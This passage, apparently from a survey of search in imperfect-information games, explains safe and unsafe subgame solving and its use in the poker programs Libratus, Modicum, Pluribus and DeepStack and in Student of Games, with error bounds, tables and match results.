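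Kubíček and colleagues also played the methods against each other in somewhat larger versions of Goofspiel and liar's dice, using learned values instead of searching to the end of the game. Unsafe solving did well in Goofspiel and badly in liar's dice, while max-margin solving did the reverse. Re-solving with the blueprint prior performed reasonably well in both. All of these games are far smaller than Texas hold'em, on which the refinement has not yet been tested.

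The re-solving and max-margin gadgets cannot improve some blueprints. One example is a blueprint for the second mover in rock-paper-scissors that always plays rock. An opponent who picks scissors loses a point against it, so the opt-out value for scissors is −1. The only strategy that still holds scissors to −1 is always playing rock. Both gadgets therefore return the blueprint, which loses a point a game to anyone who plays paper. The program could avoid this by also modelling what the opponent might have earned outside the subgame, using a learned value function in place of those other lines of play, but the game it has to solve then grows with every move.

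## Libratus: nested safe subgame solving in no-limit poker

Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built Libratus at Carnegie Mellon University to play heads-up (two-player) no-limit Texas hold'em. Safe subgame solving refines a blueprint, but it does not provide a response to opponent moves that the blueprint leaves out. Such moves are very common in no-limit poker, because players with 20,000 chips each can bet almost any whole number of them. Libratus handled them by building and solving a new subgame each time the opponent bet in the second half of a hand.

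### The blueprint and the start of real-time solving

A hand of Texas hold'em has four betting rounds. Each player receives two private cards before the first, and shared cards are dealt before each of the others. In *Libratus*, a short 2017 paper, Brown and Sandholm estimated that the game has 10¹⁶¹ decision points and that their simplified version, or abstraction, has 10¹². The abstraction kept all hands separate in the first two rounds. It sorted the 55 million possible hands of the third round into 2.5 million groups and the 2.4 billion of the fourth into 1.25 million. It also allowed only certain bet sizes, mostly round fractions or multiples of the pot that earlier poker programs had often used. It gave the opponent more sizes than Libratus, because only the opponent's bets could fall outside the list.

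A sampling version of CFR then solved the abstraction by playing simulated hands against itself. Later in the run, it usually skipped actions whose regret was already very negative, which made it about three times faster. Skipping these actions also improved the strategy shared by all hands in a group, because hands that a good player would have folded earlier no longer shifted it away from what was best for the remaining hands.

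Libratus played the blueprint in the first two betting rounds and began solving in real time at the third, or earlier if no further bets were possible. From then on it treated every hand separately and used the blueprint only to estimate what the opponent could expect to win with each hand. Brown and Sandholm's full account, *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (2018), explains that solving earlier would probably not have helped, because a subgame that large would have forced the solver to group hands, which the blueprint for those rounds did not do. Libratus also raised or lowered all its bet sizes by a random amount of up to 8% when it first solved a subgame in a hand, so its opponents kept facing unfamiliar bets.

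### Why rounding a bet is exploitable

Before Libratus, programs handled an *off-tree action*, one missing from the abstraction, by treating it as a similar action in the abstraction. This method, called *action translation*, can go wrong. Suppose, for example, that the pot holds 100 chips in the last betting round. The opponent has either a hand that is sure to win or one that is sure to lose, and the program's hand lies in between. A bluff of b chips wins 100 if the program folds and loses b if it calls, so bluffing breaks even when the program calls with probability 100/(100 + b). A program whose blueprint includes bets of 50 and 100 might therefore call two-thirds of the time against a bet of 50 and half the time against a bet of 100.

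If the opponent bets 75 and the program rounds this up to 100, it calls only half the time. A bluff then wins the 100-chip pot half the time and loses 75 chips otherwise, so it earns ½ × 100 − ½ × 75 = 12.5 chips on average. Rounding down makes the program call too often. If the opponent bets 90 with a winning hand and the program calls two-thirds of the time, the bet earns an average of 60 chips on top of the pot, whereas a bet of 100, which needs no rounding, would earn 50.

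The best translation rule of the time, the randomized pseudo-harmonic mapping, rounds a bet up or down at random. It would treat the bet of 75 as 50 with probability 3/7 and as 100 otherwise, so the program would call with probability 3/7 × 2/3 + 4/7 × 1/2 = 4/7, which is the break-even rate. But in an earlier round the hand continues after the call, and the program plays on as if the pot held 200 or 300 chips when it actually holds 250.

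### Nested subgame solving

Brown and Sandholm replace rounding with *nested subgame solving*, which computes a response to the actual bet. Their "inexpensive" method works as follows for the bet of 75.

1. The program builds a subgame that starts just after the bet. It covers every hand the opponent might hold, but it may again allow only a few bet sizes in later play.
2. For each opponent hand, the program finds the most that the opponent could have earned by choosing an action already in the blueprint. These amounts become the opt-out values. The winning hand does best by betting 100, which is worth 100 + ½ × 100 = 150. The losing hand can get 0 by giving up.
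3. The program solves the resulting gadget game. If it calls with probability c, a bet of 75 is worth 100 + 75c with the winning hand and 100 − 175c with the losing one. Neither exceeds its opt-out value as long as c lies between 4/7 and 2/3. Max-margin solving chooses c = 0.6, which leaves the opponent 5 chips worse off with either hand than if they had chosen the best action in the blueprint.
4. The program adds this solution to the blueprint, which now contains a response to 75. At the opponent's next off-tree bet, it repeats the procedure from the enlarged blueprint.

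Unsafe solving can't start after the bet, because it requires the probability that the opponent would make that bet with each hand, and the blueprint doesn't include those probabilities. The "expensive" method instead starts from the decision before the bet. It adds 75 to the opponent's options there and solves again, which determines the hands with which the opponent would bet 75. It must also recompute play after every other option, so if the off-tree action is the first in the game, the program has to solve the whole game again. Safe solving works with either method.

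### Where the guarantee weakens

A strict guarantee would require the opt-out values to be the most the opponent could win against a complete strategy that the program already had. But the blueprint has no strategy for play after a bet of 75. The program could define one by rounding and compute the best response to it, but this would take a lot of computing and give poor limits, because rounding is so exploitable. Brown and Sandholm instead use the value the opponent would get by playing as well as possible *within the abstraction*, which has no bet of 75.

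Such an estimate can be wrong. In the example, the winning hand is worth 150 only because 100 is the largest bet in the blueprint. If the opponent could also bet 150 and the program called 40% of the time to make bluffing break even, the winning hand would be worth 160. The opt-out value would be 10 chips too low, and the program would guard against the winning hand more closely than it needed to. Brown and Sandholm found that an abstraction usually needs only a few near-optimal actions to give good estimates.

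This leaves only the weaker 2Δ bound for estimated values. According to the 2018 account of Libratus, estimates can in theory make the program more exploitable than its precomputed strategy, or blueprint. This corrects the 2017 paper's claim that the solution would be no worse than the blueprint. Even the 2Δ bound requires a solver that truly maximizes the smallest margin. Solving a subgame without abstraction would ensure this, but Libratus still limited the bet sizes.

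According to a note in the 2018 account, Libratus used *unsafe* solving when a hand first reached the third betting round, and safe solving after that. Brown and Sandholm explain that unsafe solving often works well in practice and needs less precomputed information. Šustr and colleagues' classification of Libratus as sound therefore fits its safe solver better than the complete program.

### Overnight repairs

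In the first two rounds, Libratus still rounded most off-tree bets. The blueprint had many bet sizes there, which kept the errors small, and a third module reduced them further during the match against professionals. Each night, it chose three of the first-round bet sizes that the opponents had used most and that were furthest from any size in the blueprint, then computed responses to them on a supercomputer. If a computation had converged well enough by morning, Libratus added the new bet size and the response to its blueprint.

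Libratus used its opponents' bets only to choose which bet sizes to compute new responses to. The responses were approximate equilibrium strategies, meant to work against anybody rather than to target a particular player's mistakes. One variant came closer to exploitation because it left out the standard bet size that the solver otherwise offered the opponent as an alternative, and so assumed that the opponent would always choose the new size. Libratus used this variant's responses only when the opponent bet the new size most of the time.

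The project used about 25 million core hours. The blueprint took about 6 million, and real-time solving and the overnight repairs took about 3 million each. Experiments and evaluation took most of the rest.

### Measurements and the 2017 match

Brown and Sandholm measured the effect of nested solving in flop hold'em. One player could bet half the pot, three-quarters of the pot or the whole pot. The other player's blueprint did not include the three-quarter-pot bet, so that player had to respond to it by translation or by nested solving. The abstraction grouped no hands, so the missing bet was the only source of error. The table gives the second player's exploitability.

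| Response to the missing bet | Exploitability (mbb per hand) |
|---|---|
| Randomized pseudo-harmonic mapping | 1,465 |
| Re-solving, inexpensive | 150.2 |
| Reach-max-margin, expensive | 149.2 |
| Unsafe solving, expensive | 148.3 |
| Max-margin, inexpensive | 122.0 |
| Reach-max-margin, inexpensive | 119.1 |

Nested solving cut exploitability by a factor of 10 to 12. With a single bet size missing, the translating player could lose more to an opponent who knew its strategy than it would by folding every hand, which loses at most 1,000 mbb per hand. The choice among solving methods mattered far less. Solving from before the bet gave no advantage despite the extra computation, and unsafe solving did about as well as plain re-solving.

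Brown and Sandholm tested Libratus in the full game against Baby Tartanian8, their earlier program, which won the 2016 computer poker competition. The blueprint alone lost by 8 ± 15 mbb per hand, which is no clear difference. With nested solving, Libratus won by 63 ± 28 mbb per hand, so most of its advantage over the older program came from search. It still won by 59 ± 28 when restricted to bet sizes in Baby Tartanian8's abstraction, so the margin did not depend on bets that Baby Tartanian8 had to round.

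In January 2017 Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four professionals who specialized in the two-player game: Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou. The professionals shared a $200,000 prize pool, divided partly by performance. Libratus won by 147 mbb per hand and beat each of the four. Brown and Sandholm report a statistical significance of 99.98% (p = 0.0002). This figure assumes that the hands were independent, which is not quite true because both sides adapted during the match, but the margin is large enough that the result hardly depends on the assumption. The match did not measure exploitability, but the professionals lost heavily despite having 20 days to find a weakness they could use.

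### Stopping the search early: Modicum

Whenever Libratus solved a subgame, it solved to the end of the hand. This was too slow for the first two rounds, so the blueprint had to be detailed. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018) stops the search earlier. At the depth limit, the opponent picks one of several *continuation strategies* for the rest of the game, and each gives the state a different value. The opponent must make the same choice in all histories they can't tell apart, so the choice can't depend on the searching player's cards.

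The doubled rock-paper-scissors game shows why several strategies are needed. Suppose the first mover searches one move ahead. If the second mover's only continuation is the equilibrium mixture, every strategy for the first mover looks equally good. Adding "always rock" and "always paper" as continuations imposes the conditions p ≥ 2s and 2s ≥ r from the first section. These rule out many bad strategies, but the first mover could still always play paper, which loses two points a game to scissors. Adding "always scissors" imposes r ≥ p, and the search then finds the equilibrium.

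Brown, Sandholm and Amos prove that, in two-player zero-sum games, the method recovers an equilibrium strategy for the subgame if the searching player has followed an equilibrium strategy up to that point. The searching player must also know what the opponent could get at each information set at the start of the subgame, and what every deterministic opponent strategy would earn from each state at the depth limit against the equilibrium strategy.

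No program can list all those strategies in a large game, so Modicum, the poker program that Brown and colleagues built, uses a handful. The guarantee then becomes approximate, and the quality of the approximation is unknown. Even a few strategies give the opponent many options, though, because the opponent chooses separately at each information set. With ten strategies and 100 information sets, there are 10¹⁰⁰ combinations.

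In the second betting round, Modicum uses four strategies. One is the blueprint, and the other three are versions of it biased toward folding, calling or raising. Each multiplies the probability of its favored action by ten and then rescales the probabilities. These strategies are sensible because reweighting the actions in an exact equilibrium strategy still gives a best response to the other player's equilibrium strategy. For the first round, Modicum builds a set of ten strategies by repeatedly solving a depth-limited game and adding an approximate best response to the solution.

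In an experiment in flop hold'em, depth-limited solving became less exploitable with more continuation strategies. The opponent again made a three-quarter-pot bet that the blueprint lacked. With one continuation strategy, depth-limited solving was more exploitable than action translation, but with 16 its exploitability was close to that of a strategy computed with the missing bet included. Solving to the end of the game would have given slightly better play but required a subgame about 10,000 times as large.

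Modicum needed 700 core hours to prepare and ran on a four-core processor with 16 gigabytes of memory. Baby Tartanian8 needed about 2 million core hours and 18 terabytes. The table shows Modicum's results, with 95% confidence intervals, against Baby Tartanian8 and Slumbot, the 2018 competition winner.

| Version of Modicum | Against Baby Tartanian8 (mbb per hand) | Against Slumbot (mbb per hand) |
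|---|---|---|
| Blueprint only | −57 ± 13 | −11 ± 8 |
| Search with one continuation strategy | −10 ± 8 | −1 ± 15 |
| Search with several | 6 ± 5 | 11 ± 9 |

The final margins are narrow, and Brown and colleagues thought Modicum was probably weaker than Libratus. More importantly, search turned a clearly inferior blueprint that took little computing power to produce into a program that could beat both champions.

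### Pluribus and six players

Pluribus extended this approach to six-player no-limit hold'em. Its blueprint took 12,400 core hours to compute, which would cost about $144 on rented machines (Brown and Sandholm, 2019). Pluribus plays the blueprint for most of the first round and searches in all later rounds. At the depth limit, every player still in the hand, including Pluribus, chooses among four continuation strategies. In Modicum, only the opponent had this choice, which made the program play too defensively. Both arrangements are sound in theory for two-player zero-sum games.

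The search in Pluribus is unsafe because it assumes that the other players have followed the strategy Pluribus computed for them. In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Brown and Sandholm (2019) justify this by arguing that careful unsafe search tends to win more in direct play than safe search, and that it is about four times faster because it can ignore hands that players would already have folded.

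To limit the risk, Pluribus always starts its subgame at the beginning of the current betting round. If an opponent makes an off-tree bet, Pluribus adds that bet and solves the whole round again, much as in the expensive method. The solver can then revise its model of how the opponents have played during the round. Pluribus keeps its own past actions fixed, but only for the hand it holds. Otherwise the new solution might have Pluribus taking a different action earlier in the round, and the strategy it gives for the current situation could be meaningless.

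Brown and Sandholm argue that unsafe solving usually gives low exploitability when it starts just after new cards appear, as it does here. They cite the two-player experiments from 2017. But in the large flop game from those experiments, unsafe solving also started just after new cards appeared, and it failed badly.

With six players, even a safe method would not restore the two-player guarantee. With more than two players, an equilibrium only means that no player gains by deviating alone. If two opponents change their strategies together, even by accident, a third player may lose. If each player computes a different equilibrium, their combined strategies may not form one. CFR still keeps each player's regret low, but its average strategy need not converge to an equilibrium.

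The case for Pluribus is therefore empirical. In one experiment, a single copy played five professionals at a time for 10,000 hands and won 48 mbb per hand, with a standard error of 25. In another, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies, and Pluribus won 32 mbb per hand, with a standard error of 15. The one-sided p-values were 0.028 and 0.014. A two-sided test would double them and put the first slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05. The results show strong play, but they are less decisive than the Libratus match, and the professionals had far fewer hands to look for weaknesses.

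A partial guarantee for more than two players arrived only in November 2026. Li and Huang (2026), in *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games*, measure a set of strategies by its best-response gap, the most any one player could gain by deviating alone. The two-player safety proof relies on the opponent's gain being the searching player's loss, but with three players, value can also move between opponents.

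In one example, player A switches to an action that takes a point from B and gives it to C, leaving A's own payoff unchanged. B can avoid the loss by responding differently, so B now has a reason to deviate and the gap has risen. The problem is visible only in C's margin, because the most B can earn is the same as before.

Li and Huang prove that solving a subgame raises the gap by at most the sum of four terms:

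- the amount the searching player could have gained in the subgame by responding better to the blueprint
- the amount of this gain that the new strategy still misses
- the amount by which the opponents' best responses in the subgame beat their blueprint values, added up over all opponents
- a term for changes in the players' total winnings, which is zero in poker unless the house takes a cut

A program can compute this sum after each search and keep the blueprint if the result is too high. When Li and Huang used the standard gadget game without this check, 29% of updates in three-player Kuhn poker and 2% in three-player Leduc raised the gap by more than a small tolerance. The check rejected all of these, but it also rejected others, accepting 41% of gadget updates in Kuhn poker and 86% in Leduc. In six-player Kuhn poker, the check took 27 seconds and the solving took 170 minutes. Li and Huang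 propose adding the check to programs like Pluribus, but they tested it only on these small games. A small gap also gives no protection when several opponents change their strategies at once.

### Poker programs in 2025 and 2026

The annual computer poker competition ended in 2018, partly because its limits on computing no longer suited programs that search. Much of the newer evidence comes from a company that sells poker training. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's commercial program, GTO Wizard AI, which combines learning from self-play with solving in real time. In a test the company ran itself in 2022, the program beat Slumbot by 194 ± 41 mbb per hand over 150,000 hands. Slumbot plays from a precomputed strategy with a limited set of bet sizes. The result confirms the advantage of search over such programs, but it doesn't show how GTO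 Wizard AI would do against Libratus.

Provost and colleagues also had general-purpose language models play 5,000 hands each against GTO Wizard AI. The best of those available in March 2026, GPT-5.3 at its highest reasoning setting, lost 160 ± 30 mbb per hand, while the much older GPT-4 lost 1,362. The models had no solver or other tools. They seemed to choose the best action for the hand they held without considering what they would do with their other possible hands, so their bets gave away too much about their cards. *PokerSkill* (2026) gives a language model rule-based poker knowledge instead of training it or using a solver, and describes the resulting play as expert-level.

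## DeepStack and Student of Games: continual re-solving with learned values

Researchers in Edmonton and Prague built DeepStack at about the same time as Libratus, and it plays the same game, two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) describes how the program solves a new subgame for every decision from the first betting round onward, without a blueprint. The program keeps only two lists of numbers from its earlier decisions, and neural networks estimate the values of play beyond the current betting round.

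### What DeepStack keeps between decisions

The first list is DeepStack's own range, and the second contains a counterfactual value for each hand the opponent might hold. The gadget game of Burch and colleagues needs the same two lists and uses the opponent's values as opt-out values. DeepStack can therefore rebuild a safe strategy for the current subgame, use it for one action and discard it. Moravčík and colleagues call this *continual re-solving*.

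When a hand begins, all of DeepStack's possible hands are equally likely, and the opponent's values are what each hand is worth before any betting. DeepStack then updates the lists as follows:

- **After its own action**, it replaces the opponent's values with those that its latest solution gives for play after that action. It also updates its range by Bayes' rule, multiplying the entry for each hand by the probability of taking the action with that hand.
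- **After new public cards**, it takes the opponent's values for those cards from its latest solution. It sets its range to zero for any hand that contains one of them.
- **After an opponent's action**, it changes nothing.

DeepStack holds only one hand, but it computes action probabilities for every hand it could hold. It needs these probabilities to update its range, because the opponent can't see which hand it has.

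### Why it needs no record of the opponent's strategy

Leaving both lists alone after an opponent's bet looks like a mistake, since a bet usually says something about the bettor's cards. Kuhn poker shows why it works. Suppose a program using continual re-solving plays second and has computed an equilibrium for the whole game. Against its strategy, the first player can win −1 chips on average with the jack, −1/3 with the queen and 7/6 with the king. The program stores these three values. (Strictly, counterfactual values would also include the 1/3 chance of being dealt each card, but this factor makes no difference here.)

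The first player now bets. The program has to choose probabilities j, q and k of calling with the jack, queen and king. A bet wins one chip if the program folds, and it wins or loses two if the program calls. Holding each of the first player's cards to its stored value gives three conditions:

- jack: 1 − 3(q + k)/2 ≤ −1
- queen: 1 + (j − 3k)/2 ≤ −1/3
- king: 1 + (j + q)/2 ≤ 7/6

The condition for the jack is that q + k is at least 4/3, so q is at least 1/3. The condition for the king is that j + q is at most 1/3. The only solution is to fold the jack, call one time in three with the queen and always call with the king, which is the equilibrium strategy. The calculation does not use the probability that the first player bets with each card.

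An unsafe solver would use it. If the solver assumed that the first player bets every king and a third of the jacks, calling and folding with the queen would be equally good, so it might always fold the queen. Bluffing with the jack would then lose half a chip on average instead of one.

The queen's stored value of −1/3 is what the first player gets by checking. Betting the queen earns only −1/2 against the equilibrium strategy. After a bet, the program still uses −1/3 as the limit, so the value of betting the queen could rise from −1/2 to −1/3. This is harmless because the first player could already get −1/3 by checking. Moravčík and colleagues prove that if the limit for each hand is the most the opponent could have earned from any action at that point, a new strategy that respects these limits is no more exploitable than the old one. In the terms of Reach subgame solving, DeepStack gives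 the opponent the full gift after every possible action, which is safe because the opponent can take only one of them.

The same rule means DeepStack doesn't need to round bets. If the opponent bets 75 chips, DeepStack builds a subgame with the actual 75 chips in the pot and keeps the limits it already had. Libratus's low-computation method sets its opt-out values in the same way, but only in the second half of a hand. Both programs can therefore set the limit too low when an unlisted bet would be worth more to the opponent.

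DeepStack estimates the opponent's range at the start of each round to speed up the solver. When the opponent has already acted in the round, it deals the opponent's hands in the gadget game from a mixture of 90% estimated range and 10% uniform. This preserves the safety guarantee because every hand keeps some probability. When DeepStack acts first, it makes the opponent enter the subgame 90% of the time with a hand drawn from the estimate, which sacrifices the guarantee if the estimate is wrong. The refinement that Kubíček and colleagues later proposed also forces some entries, but it stays safe because it lets the probability of forced entry shrink to zero.

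### One decision, step by step

Suppose the first three public cards, the flop, are on the table and it is DeepStack's turn.

1. It builds a lookahead tree from the current public state to the end of the betting round. For its own next action, the tree includes folding, calling, betting half the pot or the whole pot, and betting everything. Later actions have fewer options. It adds the gadget game's opening choice for the opponent.
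2. It runs 1,000 iterations of a CFR variant. In each iteration, it works out both players' ranges throughout the tree from their current strategies.
3. Where the betting round ends, it asks a neural network for values. The inputs are the pot size, the public cards including a possible next card, and both ranges. The outputs are counterfactual values for every hand of each player.
4. It passes these values back up the tree and updates the regrets. The opponent's regrets for entering or opting out also change, which gives the opponent a new range in the next iteration.
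5. It averages the last 500 strategies, draws an action for the hand it actually holds, and stores its new range and the opponent's average values after that action.

DeepStack must query the network again in each iteration because the ranges change as the solver runs. Before the flop, this takes especially long because there are 22,100 possible flops. DeepStack therefore uses a third network to estimate the average value over all of them, and evaluates every flop separately only in the last 20 iterations. After the fourth public card, the turn, it solves to the end of the hand without a value network.

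Looking only four actions ahead would reduce the game from about 10¹⁶⁰ decision points to at most 10¹⁷. Restricting the bet sizes reduces this to about 10⁷, which a single 2016 graphics card could solve in under five seconds. In a test on 100 random situations after the last public card, a tree whose only bets were pot-sized and all-in was about a ninth as large as one with nine bet sizes. After the same number of iterations, the total error in the values was 25.5 mbb per hand for the smaller tree and 18.1 for the larger one. The choice of bets also matters, since replacing the pot-sized bet with a half-pot bet raised the smaller tree's error to 58.2.

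### Training the value networks

A *counterfactual value network* must estimate values even for ranges that no sensible player would have, because CFR passes through such ranges before it converges. Moravčík and colleagues therefore trained the network on random situations instead of hands from actual play. To generate a range, they sorted the possible hands by strength, divided them into a weaker and a stronger half, and split the probability between the halves at random. They repeated this within each half until they reached single hands. The resulting ranges are varied, but the probabilities of hands of similar strength still tend to be correlated.

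They then worked backwards from the end of the game:

- For the turn network, they solved 10 million random situations to the end of the hand. This took over 175 core years.
- For the flop network, they solved 1 million situations to the end of the flop betting and used the turn network for the values beyond. This took half a year of computing on one graphics processor.
- For the network used before the flop, they averaged the flop network's outputs over all 22,100 flops in each of 10 million situations.

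Each network has seven hidden layers of 500 units. A final step adjusts the outputs so that one player's expected gain equals the other's expected loss. The two main networks group hands into 1,000 buckets to estimate values, but DeepStack still distinguishes every hand when it chooses an action. *Analysis and Optimization of Deep Counterfactual Value Networks*, a 2018 paper, identifies this bucketing as a possible source of wrong predictions, which could make the resulting strategy highly exploitable.

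The flop network did much worse on new situations than on its training examples, with an average loss of 0.034 against 0.008 (based on errors as fractions of the pot). The turn network, which was trained on ten times as many examples, had a smaller gap, with losses of 0.026 and 0.016 respectively. These figures may overstate the error, because a subgame can have several equilibria with different values for individual hands. A network that correctly predicts the values of one equilibrium still incurs a loss if the solver found another.

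Such networks are expensive and difficult to train, so the alternative from Modicum is still used. *Look-ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (2025) learns the value of each combination of the two players' continuation strategies, instead of a value function that takes ranges as input. It can learn these values while it learns a model of the game, without a second phase of training.

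### What the error bound says

After d re-solves, DeepStack's method has an exploitability of at most

(d + 1)k/√T + (2d + 1)jε.

T is the number of CFR iterations in each search. ε is the maximum error of the network in any subgame, where the error is the total difference between the network's values and those of the nearest equilibrium over all the opponent's hands. The constants k and j depend on the game and on where the lookahead trees end. In the proof, k grows with the number of information sets in a tree, and j is the number of subgames below it.

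The first search, from the start of the game, contributes at most k/√T because it stops after T iterations, and at most jε because the network's values are inexact. Each re-solve adds both amounts again, plus up to ε for errors in the opponent's stored values. Since j is at least one, this extra ε is at most jε, and adding up the terms gives the bound. With four re-solves, the bound is 5k/√T + 9jε. Quadrupling the number of iterations halves the first term, but only a better network can reduce the second.

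The constants are far too large for the bound to be a useful estimate of how exploitable DeepStack is at poker. The bound is useful because it shows that errors add up over a hand rather than multiply, so it grows only in proportion to the number of decisions.

The theorem does not cover the program that played the matches either. Moravčík and colleagues acknowledge that restricting the bet sizes voids the guarantee. The proof also assumes that the stored values are what a best-responding opponent could earn, whereas DeepStack stores the opponent's average earnings from the solver's self-play. In their preliminary tests on smaller games, these self-play values generally produced less exploitable strategies. They suggest that best-response values rise slightly with every inexact search, and that the lower self-play values offset this. The later Student of Games paper includes a proof that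 covers self-play values.

### The 2016 matches

The International Federation of Poker helped recruit 33 professionals from 17 countries to play DeepStack online in November and December 2016. Each had four weeks to play 3,000 hands, and the three best finishers would receive 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 Canadian dollars. Only 11 finished, one of them after the deadline. The professionals played 44,852 hands in total, and DeepStack won 492 ± 220 mbb per hand (95% interval).

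Luck has a large effect on results over so few hands, so the researchers also used AIVAT, which estimates how much each deal and each of DeepStack's random choices changed the expected result and subtracts those changes from the score. The estimated changes average zero over all possible outcomes, so subtracting them introduces no bias, even if the estimates are poor. DeepStack's value function supplied the estimates. The corrected result was 486 ± 40 mbb per hand. Reaching that precision from the raw scores would have taken about 30 times as many hands.

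The correction made a big difference for individual players. Martin Sturc, who ranked first, won 515 mbb per hand from DeepStack in chips, but AIVAT estimated that he would have lost 70 ± 119 mbb per hand with average luck. He was the only one of the 11 finishers whom DeepStack did not beat by a statistically significant margin.

DeepStack was therefore arguably the first program to beat professionals at this game, a few weeks before Libratus. But its opponents were less demanding than the four specialists who played Libratus. Among the professionals who finished, estimated losses to DeepStack ranged from 70 to over 1,000 mbb per hand, which suggests that some were much weaker at the two-player game, or less committed, than others.

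### Local best response and the rematch with Slumbot

Moravčík and colleagues looked for weaknesses in DeepStack with *local best response*. This method uses DeepStack's action probabilities to track DeepStack's range, and at each turn it chooses the action that would be best if nobody bet again. A true best response must do at least as well, so any profit the method makes is a lower bound on DeepStack's exploitability.

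Local best response won between 3,302 and 4,675 mbb per hand against Hyperborean, Slumbot and Act1, three programs from the annual computer poker competition. Folding every hand loses only 750. Another test program kept every hand separate but allowed only pot-sized and all-in bets, and it still lost 2,403 to local best response because it had to round other bets to those sizes. Local best response lost to DeepStack by at least 383 mbb per hand in every setting tried. DeepStack could still have had a comparable weakness, but finding it would take a more capable search.

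DeepStack's approach could still lose matches despite its low exploitability by this test. In *Unlocking the Potential of Deep Counterfactual Value Networks*, Zarick, Pellegrino and colleagues (2020) report that their reimplementation of DeepStack lost to Slumbot by 63 ± 40 mbb per hand. They then ran CFR closer to convergence, reduced the network's error and allowed more bet sizes. The improved program, Supremus, beat Slumbot by 176 ± 44 mbb per hand over 150,000 hands with the same time limits. The first two changes address the two terms of the error bound, and the third relaxes the restriction on bet sizes that had voided the bound. Since the program that lost was a reimplementation, the result is weaker evidence about the original DeepStack than about how much the method depends on these details.

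### Monte Carlo Continual Resolving

DeepStack relies on several features of poker. After the deal, everyone sees every action, the players take turns, and only one of them can act in any public state. In phantom tic-tac-toe, where players can't see each other's marks, a player may act several times in one public state by trying squares that turn out to be occupied, and the opponent doesn't know how many attempts the player made.

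The 2019 paper by Šustr and colleagues adapts continual re-solving to any two-player zero-sum game in which players remember what they have seen and done. Their program searches again only when it enters a public state where it has no strategy yet. The gadget game starts from the earliest histories in that public state, so no starting history is a continuation of another. The program's exploitability is at most the sum of the errors in the stored values and in the gadget-game solutions.

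Monte Carlo Continual Resolving is a version of continual re-solving that uses no value network. It samples complete games from the current point to the end and applies a sampling form of CFR. If it computes the opponent's values exactly, then with high probability its exploitability shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. In practice it has to estimate those values, and a plain average over iterations can be inaccurate. In a small variant of rock-paper-scissors, these averages eventually moved away from the correct values. Giving more weight to iterations whose strategies were more likely to reach the history solved the problem.

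The results in play were mixed. The method did better than one version of Online Outcome Sampling in liar's dice and a generic poker game. The stored values settled quickly in those two games but slowly in Goofspiel and phantom tic-tac-toe. Public states in phantom tic-tac-toe record only the number of moves made, so re-solving from them hardly narrows the game. The method also lost to a popular form of Monte Carlo tree search in every game except the small version of liar's dice. That search has no guarantee and is usually very exploitable, but an equilibrium strategy isn't designed to exploit such weaknesses.

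### Growing the tree

*Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2021) combines continual re-solving with ideas from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that taught itself chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself. AlphaZero extends its search tree where play looks promising, rather than searching every line to the same depth. DeepStack's fixed trees work in poker because betting rounds are short, but they would be wasteful in Go, where a game lasts hundreds of moves.

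Student of Games searches with *growing-tree CFR*. It starts with the current public state and the states one action away, then alternates between two phases:

1. In the regret update phase, it runs CFR on the current tree and gets values at the edge of the tree from a network, as DeepStack does.
2. In the expansion phase, it draws a possible hidden situation from the current ranges and follows a line of play until it leaves the tree. It then adds new public states there.

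Half of the time, the expansion phase chooses actions by AlphaZero's rule, which favors actions that have high estimated values, that the network gives high probability, or that the search has rarely tried. The other half of the time, it samples actions from CFR's average strategy. The sampled lines determine only where the tree grows, and CFR still computes the strategy over the whole tree. The program adds one action at a time in chess and Go, where a single good move is enough, but adds all the actions in games with hidden information, where a good strategy may have to mix several of them.

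Each CFR update visits the whole tree, so total computation grows with the square of the number of iterations. The balance between expansions and updates differs greatly between games. In poker, the program expands the tree ten times per search and runs 100 CFR updates per expansion, for a total of 1,000. In its strongest chess configuration, it makes 60,000 expansions and runs one CFR update for every ten.

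A selectively grown tree may not contain the public state that play reaches next. Student of Games then starts its new gadget game from the nearest earlier state for which it has values, and grows the tree only below the current state. With D re-solves, its exploitability is at most

(5D + 2)(Fε + NU√(A/T)).

F is the number of states at the edge of the tree, and ε is the network's error at each. N is the number of information sets inside the tree, U is the largest possible difference in value, and A is the largest number of actions. The first search contributes the 2, with one for each player's regret. Each re-solve contributes 5, partly because the bound must allow for self-play values that are too high or too low. As in DeepStack's bound, errors grow linearly with the number of decisions. Schmid and colleagues measure the network's error against nearly optimal strategies because exact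 equilibrium values can jump when a range changes slightly.

### Sound self-play

DeepStack's designers had to divide poker into rounds and train a network for each. Student of Games uses one network per game and trains it by self-play. Every decision during self-play uses the re-solving gadget, so that successive searches don't compute pieces of different equilibria. Schmid and colleagues call this *sound self-play*.

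Each search queries the network about many public states with particular ranges. The program saves some of these queries and later solves each with a fresh search, whose values become training targets. It also saves some of the queries that the fresh searches generate, so the network also learns about situations that never arise in the practice games. Accurate values first appear near the end of the game, where a search can reach the final result, and spread to earlier states as the network improves. With unlimited memory and enough iterations per search, the process would converge to the correct values. ReBeL also learns values by self-play on public belief states, but makes its searches safe in a different way.

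Training differs among the four games. The published settings for Go turn off the saved queries, so the network there learns its values only from the results of games, much as AlphaZero's does. A Go version that did use recursive queries trailed AlphaZero by about 1,400 rating points instead of 1,170.

### Results against specialist programs

Schmid and colleagues trained Student of Games and AlphaZero with similar amounts of hardware and held tournaments in chess and Go. The table gives Elo ratings relative to a fast setting of Stockfish in chess and to GnuGo in Go, which are both rated zero. A lead of 400 points corresponds to an expected score of about 91%.

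| Chess program | Elo | Go program | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, 60,000 simulations | 592 | AlphaZero, 16,000 simulations | 3,139 |
| Stockfish 8, 16 threads, 4 seconds | 530 | Student of Games, 16,000 simulations | 1,970 |
| Student of Games, 60,000 simulations | 420 | Pachi, 100,000 simulations | 869 |
| Stockfish 8, 4 threads, 1 second | 382 | Pachi, 10,000 simulations | 231 |

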